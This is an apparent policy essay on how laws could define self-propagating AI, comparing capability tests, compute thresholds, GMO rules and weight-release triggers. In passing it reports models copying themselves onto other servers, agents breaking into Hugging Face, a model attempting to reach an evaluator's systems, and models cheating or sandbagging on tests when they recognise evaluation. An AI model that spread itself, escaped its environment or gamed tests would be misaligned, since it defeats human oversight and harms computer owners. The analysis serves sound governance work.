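If a rule applies to electric bicycles that can exceed 25 kilometres an hour, two people can test the same bicycle and disagree about whether it qualifies. It may reach 27 with a light rider and a full battery, but only 23 with a heavy rider and a worn battery. A workable rule therefore has to specify which ability counts, how much of it is needed, the test conditions, who runs the test, and what happens if the result is unclear.

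### What a capability test has to specify

A definition of self-propagating AI could cover any system that can install a working copy of a capable model on a computer without the owner's consent, when the copy can then do the same.

The capability level is how often the system must succeed, and against what resistance. A model that succeeds in one of a hundred attempts and a model that succeeds in 80 are both "able" to do the task. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest setting the level by deciding how much risk is acceptable, mapping the steps that lead to the harm, and finding the capability at which the risk becomes too high. They think this calculation should inform the level but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

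Test conditions include the tools, time and money the model gets, how well the target computers are defended, and whether the tester first removes the training that makes the model refuse. The number of attempts alone can determine the result. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

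Developers know their own models best, but they also have the most to lose from a high score. Government testers don't have that conflict of interest, though they usually depend on developers for access.

The law needs a default for unclear test results. It can treat the model as restricted until somebody shows that it is safe, treat it as unrestricted until somebody shows that it is dangerous, or require the developer to contain it and test again. In a criminal case, doubt normally favours the accused, but a drafter who wants caution can avoid this by making it an offence to release a model without a clear negative result.

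### European law, scientists' statements and company policies

The European Union's AI Act mentions self-replication only in Recital 110, which lists models "making copies of themselves" among possible systemic risks. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act but impose no duties. The binding articles place stricter duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A small model that copied itself well but was otherwise ordinary would probably fall outside this class, unless the European Commission designated it.

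The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It lists self-replication among the capabilities to consider when looking for systemic risks, and developers who sign it must always assess four risks, including loss of control. They must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, test with realistic tools and effort, guard against models that deliberately underperform, and leave a safety margin. But each developer chooses its own tiers, so two companies could classify the same self-copying model differently.

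In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The principle is clear, but as a legal test it lacks a threshold for how often a system must succeed, so one that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would cross the line. The test might also miss what Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade Research's experiment, because the Qwen model it installed was not a copy of itself and was probably less capable.

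The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples included systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation and, separately, systems that people cannot immediately shut down, but it did not set a threshold for either.

Companies have written more precise definitions. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that showed early signs of self-replication, defined as a 50% success rate across a list of tasks. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, described a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind dropped that capability level in its 2025 revision, and Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their rules too. A legislature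 that wants to copy a replication threshold may have to use the older versions.

### The American bills of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. The summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has a two-part definition. The first part covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a wide variety of mental tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

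"Match" sets a lower standard than the word "superintelligence" suggests, and a court would have to decide whether a system must match an average adult or the best specialist. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. A prosecutor could have cited that remark as evidence that the ban covered Astra, had it been in force.

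Neither part of the definition mentions copying or recall, so a narrow program that spread across the internet but could do little else would probably be legal. The sponsors also describe resistance to shutdown in two ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists systems able to subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban, which would make developing one a crime. In the summary, that ability is a fault to repair, and a new federal agency would supervise its removal.

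Representative Brad Sherman of California proposed widening a definition in the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would add any AI process that "may possess" the capability to threaten the continuity of government or cause a widespread loss of human control. It would also add any process that may possess "one or more indicator properties" of self-awareness, ambition or self-preservation.

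An indicator property is presumably a sign that something else may be present. A system would therefore qualify if it might have a sign of what Sherman fears, so doubt about whether the sign is present, or about what it indicates, would favour coverage. One listed sign of self-awareness is a system's capacity to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time. A warehouse robot has this capacity if it tracks the position of its own arm. Hacking is a listed sign of ambition, so an AI tool that security firms use to test their clients' networks could qualify too.

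This definition omits self-replication. Sherman's companion *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) mentions it, but only expresses the view that the government should work with AI companies on research into controlling such abilities.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) names a clearer ability, conducting AI research and development autonomously, but treats it as something to measure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could agree to test a developer's frontier model before deployment only if the test covered this ability. The developer would also have to disclose, on request, how much AI had contributed to building the model. NIST's director would determine what counts as a "frontier" system.

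The bill sets no pass mark and imposes no duty on developers that don't sign a testing agreement. This suits its purpose, which *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes as monitoring how capable these systems are becoming. The measurements could help a later legislature choose a threshold for self-improvement, but they would reveal little about self-propagation.

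The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) relies least on capability. It defines a covered technology as an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. But the secretary of homeland security would have to update the definition every year and consider, among other things, what the systems can do and how developers make the weights available. The secretary might therefore be able to add a capability test without another vote in Congress.

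The secretary could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding a capability from monitors or accessing its own weights without permission. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill. Yet OpenAI's agents began that break-in during a structured test, so the company could argue that it was not covered. The government could answer that the exception ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The draft is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI linked its models to the break-in, so its drafters did not have that case in mind.

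| Text | Ability | Level | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General capability, with self-replication as one factor | Equal to the most advanced models; developers add their own tiers | Mostly developers |
| Beijing statement | Copying or improving itself without human approval and help | None | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Early signs of self-replication | 50% across listed tasks | Anthropic |
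| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Broad human-level ability, or disempowering humanity | "Match or exceed" | New federal agency |
| Sherman amendment | Threats to human control, or signs of self-awareness, ambition or self-preservation | "May possess" | Nobody named |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Autonomous AI research | None | NIST |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None at first | $100 million of computing power | Nobody; the secretary calculates the cost |

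### Reasons to use capability

A system's ability to spread is much more closely tied to the harm than the size of its training run is. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better indicator of risk than computing power and easier to measure than the risk itself. They would use computing power as a first filter and capability as a key trigger for safeguards. Palisade's results support giving capability more weight than computing power, since the small Qwen3.6-27B did much better than GPT-5, once OpenAI's leading model.

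A capability-based definition also still applies when techniques change. A rule covering systems that can install working copies of a model on other people's computers would apply equally to today's language models and to designs not yet invented.

Developers can also get a system out of the class by removing the relevant ability and proving that the ability is gone. A definition based on the size of the training run would not allow this, because a company cannot undo the run.

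### Objections and replies

#### The ability shows only after training

A developer can estimate the cost of a training run in advance but cannot know exactly what the model will be able to do. If a law bans *developing* systems with a certain ability, a company may learn from its own tests that it has committed a crime. With 20 years in prison at stake, some companies would prefer not to run the tests.

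A drafter can avoid this by making the offence depend on what the developer does next. The developer would have to test at fixed points, keep the model contained until the results arrived, and, if the model had the ability, remove it or stop. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the developer uses it. A regulator could use computing power to decide which training runs need such tests. This threshold would miss a small model that is good at spreading, so the law should also require a test before anyone releases a model's weights.

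#### Results depend on the tester

A low score can result from a weak model or a weak test. In Palisade's tests, counting refusals as failures cut one model's score by more than half. A developer that wanted a low score could allow the model few attempts, give it poor tools and count its refusals as failures.

Regulators can require a minimum testing effort, such as ten attempts at each task with tools at least as good as those sold to the public. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the tester should first remove the model's refusals, because users will do so. Even a thorough test cannot show that nobody will get better performance from the model next year. Regulators can allow for this with a safety margin, such as starting the restriction at a 30% success rate if the danger begins at 50%.

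High scores can mislead too, because models sometimes cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests, and it treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one cybersecurity test, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A simple count of completed tasks would record that run as a failure, even though, for a law about systems that escape control, it is stronger evidence of danger than many passes.

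#### Models often recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be a serious flaw in a law that used the score to decide whether the model was legal, and models now commonly recognise tests. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from near zero to close to American levels in a few months.

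Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. The models did worse in the tests. Telling them they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

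Newer models may be more sensitive to being told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, then adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark. With that line added, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 7% of the time, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

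*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. A regulator would need to know both to correct a test score for this effect.

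These findings all concern how models behave, not what they can do. A model that cheats less when it recognises a test still has the ability to cheat, and none of the findings shows a model hiding an ability to copy itself. The findings still matter for a legal threshold because a good law would name the ability and describe the test. Models would then probably have information about the test's purpose, which is what changed their behaviour in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

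Testers can try to bring out a hidden ability by briefly training a copy of the model on similar tasks. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover it. This works only if testers can train the model, so the law would have to require developers of hosted models to allow such training.

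Regulators can use evidence beyond test scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that deliberately stress the model. A law could let an incident in real use override a low score. If a model shows signs of deliberately underperforming on a test, the regulator should treat the result as inconclusive and apply the default.

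#### The class may grow to include most leading models

AI systems can gain the ability to spread as a by-product of improving in general skill, and Palisade's results for Anthropic's Opus models show how fast that ability can improve. If the capability threshold is fixed, a class that contains three models today could contain nearly every leading model in two years, and a ban on self-propagating AI would then apply to advanced AI in general.

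A class defined by capability is likely to grow, and that may be appropriate. If most leading models can spread across other people's computers, a definition that leaves them out is too narrow. But applying one severe penalty to the whole class becomes a problem as it grows. A legislature could instead require containment and strong security for every model above the capability threshold, and ban only releasing weights or deliberately launching a spreading system.

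The EU avoids some of this growth by comparing models with the most advanced ones, which keeps the class fairly small. But a model can then drop out because its rivals have improved, even though it can spread as well as before. Spreading also depends on how well people defend their computers. It would be better to keep the pass mark fixed and update the test targets to match typical current defences, so that a model leaves the class only if it can no longer break in.

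### A model that passes 12 of 20 tasks

Suppose a regulator gives a model 20 replication tasks, five for each of the four parts of the UK institute's RepliBench. The model passes all five on obtaining money and computing power, all five on getting its weights out, two on installing them elsewhere, and none on staying there, for a total of 12, or 60%.

The model is in the restricted class if the pass mark is 50%, but not if it is 75%. It is also excluded if the law requires 50% in *each* part, which is arguably the better rule, since a model that can't stay on a computer is unlikely to spread far.

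Twenty tasks are a small sample of everything the model might try. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of tasks passed, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The formula treats the tasks as independent, and related tasks would make the true uncertainty larger.

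That interval includes 50%, so whether the model is covered depends on who has the burden of proof. It is not covered if the regulator must show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 50%, but it is covered if the developer must show with the same confidence that the rate is below 50%. With 20 tasks, any score from 6 to 14 gives an interval that includes 50%. If a model passed 60 of 100 tasks, the whole interval would be just above 50%.

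Developers could exploit repeated testing by submitting only their lowest score. A model with a true success rate of 60% will score below 10 out of 20 about 13% of the time. If its developer runs five separate tests, the chance of at least one such score is about 50%. The law should therefore require that developers report every test and that the results be combined.

Suppose three of the model's eight failures were refusals, and two more occurred because the test software had no web browser. If it would otherwise have passed those tasks, removing the refusals raises its score to 15 out of 20, and adding a browser raises it to 17. Under a clause covering systems that "can easily be modified to" reach 75%, the model is in the class, although its measured score is 60%.

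| Rule | Is the model in the restricted class? |
|---|---|
| Passes at least 50% overall | Yes |
| Passes at least 75% overall | No |
| Passes at least 50% in each part | No |
| Regulator must show a true rate above 50% | No |
| Developer must show a true rate below 50% | Yes |
| Can easily be modified to pass 75% | Yes |

The word "easily" also needs a limit, because without one the clause might cover almost any capable model. Enough extra training could teach many of them to break into computers. A drafter could specify who makes the change and how much time and money they have, for example one skilled engineer with a week and $10,000. How easy a change is also depends on access to the weights, since anyone with modest skill can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but outsiders cannot retrain a hosted model unless they steal its weights.

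A modification clause can also change a model's legal status when the model itself hasn't changed. For example, a legal model may become restricted because someone publishes a better tool for running agents. The regulator can retest a hosted model and order its developer to withdraw it, but an open-weight model may already be on thousands of computers by then. The test before an open-weight release should therefore assume more skill and money than people are likely to put into the model at first.

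## Defining the class by how a system is made or released

A regulator cannot test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A process-based definition can apply earlier, because a developer knows how much computing it plans to use, what it is training the model to do, and whether it will publish the weights. But this kind of definition can give two identical systems different legal status because their developers made them differently.

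Regulators of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) have dealt with this drawback for decades. The European Union has mostly regulated modified plants by the technique that produced them, and Canada by their traits.

### Modified plants in Europe

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) controls the release of GMOs. It covers any non-human organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. One annex lists techniques that always count as genetic modification, such as using a virus to carry new DNA into a cell, and another exempts mutagenesis. In 2001, mutagenesis mostly meant causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful plants, which breeders had done for decades.

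The exemption did not specify which methods of mutagenesis it covered. Gene editing later let scientists make mutations at chosen places in the genome, which is also mutagenesis in the literal sense. A French farmers' union and eight associations challenged France's version of the exemption in court because they were worried about oilseed rape bred to tolerate herbicides.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2018) held that plants made by mutagenesis are GMOs, partly because the directive's annex calls mutagenesis a technique of genetic modification. The word "mutagenesis" did not settle which of these GMOs were exempt, so the judges relied on an introductory recital about techniques with "a long safety record". The directive therefore applied to methods mostly developed since 2001, which had no such record.

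Stefan Jansson, a Swedish professor who had grown a gene-edited cabbage, photographed it before and after the ruling. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told *Nature*, as EU Law Analysis (2018) reports.

The judges justified treating newer methods differently by noting that gene editing can produce modified varieties much faster and in much greater numbers than random mutagenesis, and that nobody had yet established the risks with certainty. How a product was made can be useful evidence when regulators know little about the product itself.

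But the technique had little to do with the harm that the French groups feared. They expected farmers to spray more herbicide and weeds to pick up the tolerance gene, which could happen whether breeders had used gene editing or radiation. After the ruling, the directive applied to gene-edited oilseed rape but not to oilseed rape given the same tolerance by older methods, although national governments could regulate those plants themselves.

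The directive was also hard to enforce. European laboratories reported in 2023 that no test can distinguish a gene-edited plant from an conventionally bred plant with identical DNA. An inspector at a port would have to rely on the seller's records.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding, and they are exempt from the GMO rules once an authority has verified this. All other plants under the regulation are in category 2 and still need authorisation.

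The boundary of category 1 depends on the size and number of genetic changes. Each change at a chosen place in the genome may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or delete any number. A plant may have at most three such changes in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and at most 20 changes in total for each set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so it may have up to 120 changes.

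These limits measure the size of the genetic change, which can be a poor guide to its effect. Changing one nucleotide can make a plant tolerate a herbicide. The legislators therefore excluded herbicide tolerance and production of a known insecticide from category 1, however small the edit.

The EU's regulation on new GMO techniques for plants combines a process-based definition with a test of the product and a short list of traits. EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes the change as a shift from how plants were made to what they look like genetically. That is only partly right, because to qualify for category 1, a plant must still be made either by editing DNA at chosen places or by inserting DNA that breeders could have introduced by crossing.

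The regulation came into force on July 16, 2026, but most of it will not apply until July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. The 2001 directive therefore still governs gene-edited plants as of December 2026. The Commission has not yet specified how a breeder should prove that a plant meets the numerical limits. The new regulation covers only plants, so the directive will still cover mosquitoes with gene drives after 2028.

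### Canada's novel traits

In Canada, a plant with a novel trait needs authorisation before release. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) compares the plant with similar ones already growing in the country and considers, among other things, whether it could become a weed, pass its genes to other plants or reduce biodiversity. The agency has assessed more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, over 25 of which breeders developed by conventional methods. The European directive would generally have exempted the conventionally bred plants.

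Canada's approach also has gaps, because the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Directive 94-08* lets developers decide for themselves whether a trait is novel. A developer who wrongly decides that it is not may release the plant without any assessment.

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency says its oversight is based on a product's characteristics, regardless of how it was developed, but its 2023 guidance also requires authorisation for every plant that contains foreign DNA, whatever its traits. Developers can apply this test more easily than a judgement about novelty, though it can cover a plant whose foreign DNA makes no practical difference.

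| Plant | EU directive since the 2018 ruling | EU from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant rape from older mutagenesis | Exempt | Exempt | Needs authorisation if the tolerance is new |
| Rape with the same tolerance from gene editing | Covered | Covered (category 2) | Needs authorisation if the tolerance is new |
| Cabbage with a few small edits and no herbicide tolerance | Covered | Exempt once verified (category 1) | Needs authorisation only if it could do significant harm |
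| Maize with a gene from a bacterium | Covered | Covered | Needs authorisation |

Canada's trigger is better suited to addressing the harms of herbicide tolerance, while the European directive lets regulators examine products of unfamiliar techniques before anyone knows which traits to worry about. Over time, Canada and the EU have each borrowed from the other's approach.

### How to calculate training compute

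The most common process-based definition in AI law is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations used in training above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate the number before training starts with this formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*C* is the number of calculations, *N* is the number of parameters (the trained numbers in the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six.

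For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ calculations in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 of these chips would need a year to reach 10²⁵.

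Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. GLM-5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses about 40 billion at a time. Z.ai reported training it on 28.5 trillion tokens. With the 40 billion active parameters, the formula gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is also below the European threshold. With all 744 billion, it gives about 1.3 × 10²⁶, which would be above every threshold in the table below. If a law's threshold is a number of calculations, the smaller figure is the right one, because the computer skips the inactive parameters. A drafter who includes the formula in a law should specify that it uses only active parameters.

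| Law | Threshold | Computing that counts | Role of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Original training and the developer's later modifications | More duties above $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | Training | Main duties apply above $500 million a year |

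In Europe, a developer whose model crosses the threshold can try to rebut the presumption that it poses systemic risk. California and New York use their thresholds to define a "frontier model". The three laws impose duties such as testing, reporting and publishing a safety plan, but none bans a model for crossing its threshold.

### Why training compute is a poor guide to self-propagation

Compute thresholds rely on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more computing tend to perform better overall. Self-propagation depends on a narrower set of skills, which a developer or user can improve without a large training run.

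Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that spread through computers in four countries in Palisade Research's experiment, is probably below all three thresholds. Its developer, Alibaba, trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used the same amount for Qwen3.6-27B, the formula gives about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of this size would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold and more than 600 trillion to reach the American ones.

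A developer can make a small model more capable through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability without repeating all of its training. It also runs on cheaper computers, so there are more machines it could spread to.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected material. Training it on a few thousand examples of successful break-ins might make it much better at copying itself while adding only a tiny fraction to its training compute.

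Adding tools to a model requires no training. A model that can only write text cannot copy anything, but it may gain that ability if someone connects it to a command line and a program that keeps a list of targets.

A user can also give a model more computing power while it runs, so that it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. A self-propagating system gains more of this computing power with each computer it takes over.

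Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. On those estimates, the 70-billion-parameter model above would legally remain below the European threshold but could perform like a model well above it, trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations.

It also matters which model the threshold applies to. When Claude Opus 4.6 broke into servers, it installed copies of a Qwen model rather than of itself. A threshold might cover Claude but miss Qwen, even though the Qwen copies would still be running after Anthropic had switched Claude off.

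### Four loopholes and their repairs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four ways to make a model more capable while keeping its official training compute low. It discusses the EU's AI Act and President Biden's since-revoked 2023 executive order, but a new law could have the same gaps.

| Loophole | What the developer does | Proposed repair |
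|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a model to just below the threshold, then fine-tunes it heavily | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Model reuse | Uses an existing model to teach a new one, as in distillation | Assume that reuse cut the computing needed by up to ten times |
| Model expansion | Adds parameters to a trained model and continues training | Assume a saving of 20% to 76% |
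| Computing at run time | Trains a smaller model and lets it use much more computing for each answer | Take run-time computing into account |

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁴ calculations to distil a larger model into a smaller one. If the regulator assumes that distillation cuts the calculations needed tenfold, it counts the smaller model as 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the European threshold.

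The correction for model expansion is less certain. If expansion saves 76% of the computing, a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations is equivalent to one trained from scratch with 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. If it saves only 20%, the equivalent is 3.75 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. A legislature would need to choose one figure. Otherwise, a developer and a regulator could each pick the end of the range that suited them.

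The 15% rule would not work well for self-propagation. Pistillo and Villalobos chose it because fine-tuning improves a language model's overall performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They also note that fine-tuning can have a much larger effect on narrow tasks. Breaking into computers and installing software are fairly narrow tasks, so a developer might greatly improve a model's ability to spread with far less than 15% of the original compute.

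Run-time compute is the hardest to count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of run-time compute can usually substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot know how much run-time compute its users will use. A regulator could assume a generous amount when classifying the model, but that would mean predicting the model's capability, which a test would measure more directly.

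Some laws close part of these gaps. The AI Act and California's SB 53 count fine-tuning by the original developer. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

California had tried other solutions in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. An early draft also covered any model trained with enough computing that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ calculations in 2024. This test would have kept up with better training methods, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied.

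Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the calculation. They argue that scaling laws describe the main training run, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that later developers may fine-tune the same model many times. The argument that fine-tuning adds little has weakened since 2024. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error after the main run, on the same scale as the main run.

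### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds as a first filter before capability tests, though they do not claim that compute measures danger accurately. Developers can easily calculate training compute in advance, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. Developers who evade the threshold by using less compute usually end up with a weaker model.

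This approach deals better with the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models than with the complaint that it misses dangerous ones. Later tests can be used to exempt harmless models above the threshold, but models below it never reach those tests. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little computing could pose significant risks, and they expect other laws to deal with some of these.

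The models that the threshold misses matter more for self-propagation, since a small model is easier to run on a stolen or rented computer. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would probably cover Qwen3.6-27B, but it would also require testing many more models. Distillation could still produce a smaller model.

Meeting a compute threshold should therefore not be the only way a system can qualify for the restricted class. Compute is even less relevant to recall, since a model of any size can be hosted or open-weight.

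### Training or designing a system to replicate

A law could instead apply when someone trains or designs a system to copy itself. This trigger suits the term "self-propagating" because both concern self-copying. It also suits criminal penalties because developers can easily avoid the conduct it targets. It would not cover a company whose model happened to be good at managing servers.

That is also its main weakness, because the trigger would not cover a model that learned to spread as a by-product of other training. In Palisade's experiment, a clause about *training* a system to replicate would not have covered the general-purpose models, though a clause about *designing* a system to replicate might have covered the agents built on them, if a court treated the researchers' instruction and the tools as part of the design.

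The wording should describe what the developer did and avoid the word "purpose", which caused trouble in the student competition's rule on gene drives. For example, the clause could cover anyone who rewards a model during training for installing working copies of an AI model on computers without the owners' permission, or who builds software that directs a model to do this. An investigator could look for the reward in the training code, and the developer's denial of bad intent would not matter.

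Such a clause would also cover testers who train a model on replication tasks to bring out a hidden ability, so they would need an exemption for contained work. With that exemption, the clause is a useful addition to a capability-based definition, but it cannot replace one. It would not cover most open-weight models, which are hard to recall but were never trained to replicate.

### Publishing the weights

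Publishing a model's weights is the trigger that best fits "hard to recall", because publication is usually what makes recall impossible. A regulator can also apply this trigger without predicting what the model will do, because the developer loses the ability to withdraw the model regardless.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The legislators wanted to encourage openness, which lets outsiders study and improve a model. A restriction on publishing weights would give up some of that benefit, so it should apply only to models that can do serious harm.

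A drafter can leave out harmless open-weight models by combining the trigger with a capability test, so that the restriction applies only when someone publishes a model that can spread or cause some other specified harm. Adding a compute threshold would be simpler but would probably exclude Qwen3.6-27B.

The word "publish" may be too narrow. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers under a licence, and within about a week someone posted them online. Meta could no longer withdraw the weights, even though it had not published them. A better trigger is giving the weights to anyone the developer cannot reliably get them back from. This would cover most sharing with outside researchers but not storing a model with a cloud company that must delete it on request.

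The trigger would still not cover theft, because the developer has not given the weights to anyone. A legislature can address theft with a separate duty to keep weights secure, much as it would need a containment rule for laboratory escapes.

The law must also deal with a model's descendants, because thousands of people may copy, fine-tune and repost an open-weight model. Under Europe's new plant rules, the offspring of a category 1 plant keep its status unless somebody makes further modifications that bring them under the GMO rules. An AI law could similarly let people repost an unmodified model that was lawfully released, but require a new test from anyone who publishes a version modified to act as an agent or break into computers. Enforcing this against anonymous users would be difficult, which is another reason to concentrate on the first release.

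### The developer's size or revenue

California and New York reserve many of their duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue thresholds like this spare small companies expensive paperwork and are easy to check from a company's accounts. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting up.

A developer's revenue does not indicate whether its model can spread or whether anyone can withdraw it. If two companies release identical models, a revenue test may cover only one of them. An unchanged model could also enter the class because a larger company bought the start-up that made it. A university or a group of volunteers with no revenue can publish weights just as permanently as Google can.

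Developer size is therefore a poor way to define the restricted class, whether the concern is self-propagation or difficulty of recall. It is more useful for deciding who must pay for outside audits or file regular reports. A ban on releasing a model that can spread across other people's computers should apply to everyone, and the government should offer free or subsidised tests to developers who cannot afford them.

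## Defining the class by what a system causes

An effect-based definition can depend on harm that *has occurred* or on harm that is *likely*. If the harm has occurred, a court can look at what happened, so this form suits compensation, punishment and duties to report, but it cannot prevent the first disaster. A definition based on likely harm can support a ban before release, but someone has to forecast what the system will do. Most existing laws of either kind also rely on something else, such as a list or the intention behind an act.

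### California's law on "computer contaminants"

California already makes it a crime to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer. Section 502 of its Penal Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), defines a contaminant as computer instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information "without the intent or permission of the owner of the information". Its main examples are viruses and worms that are "self-replicating or self-propagating".

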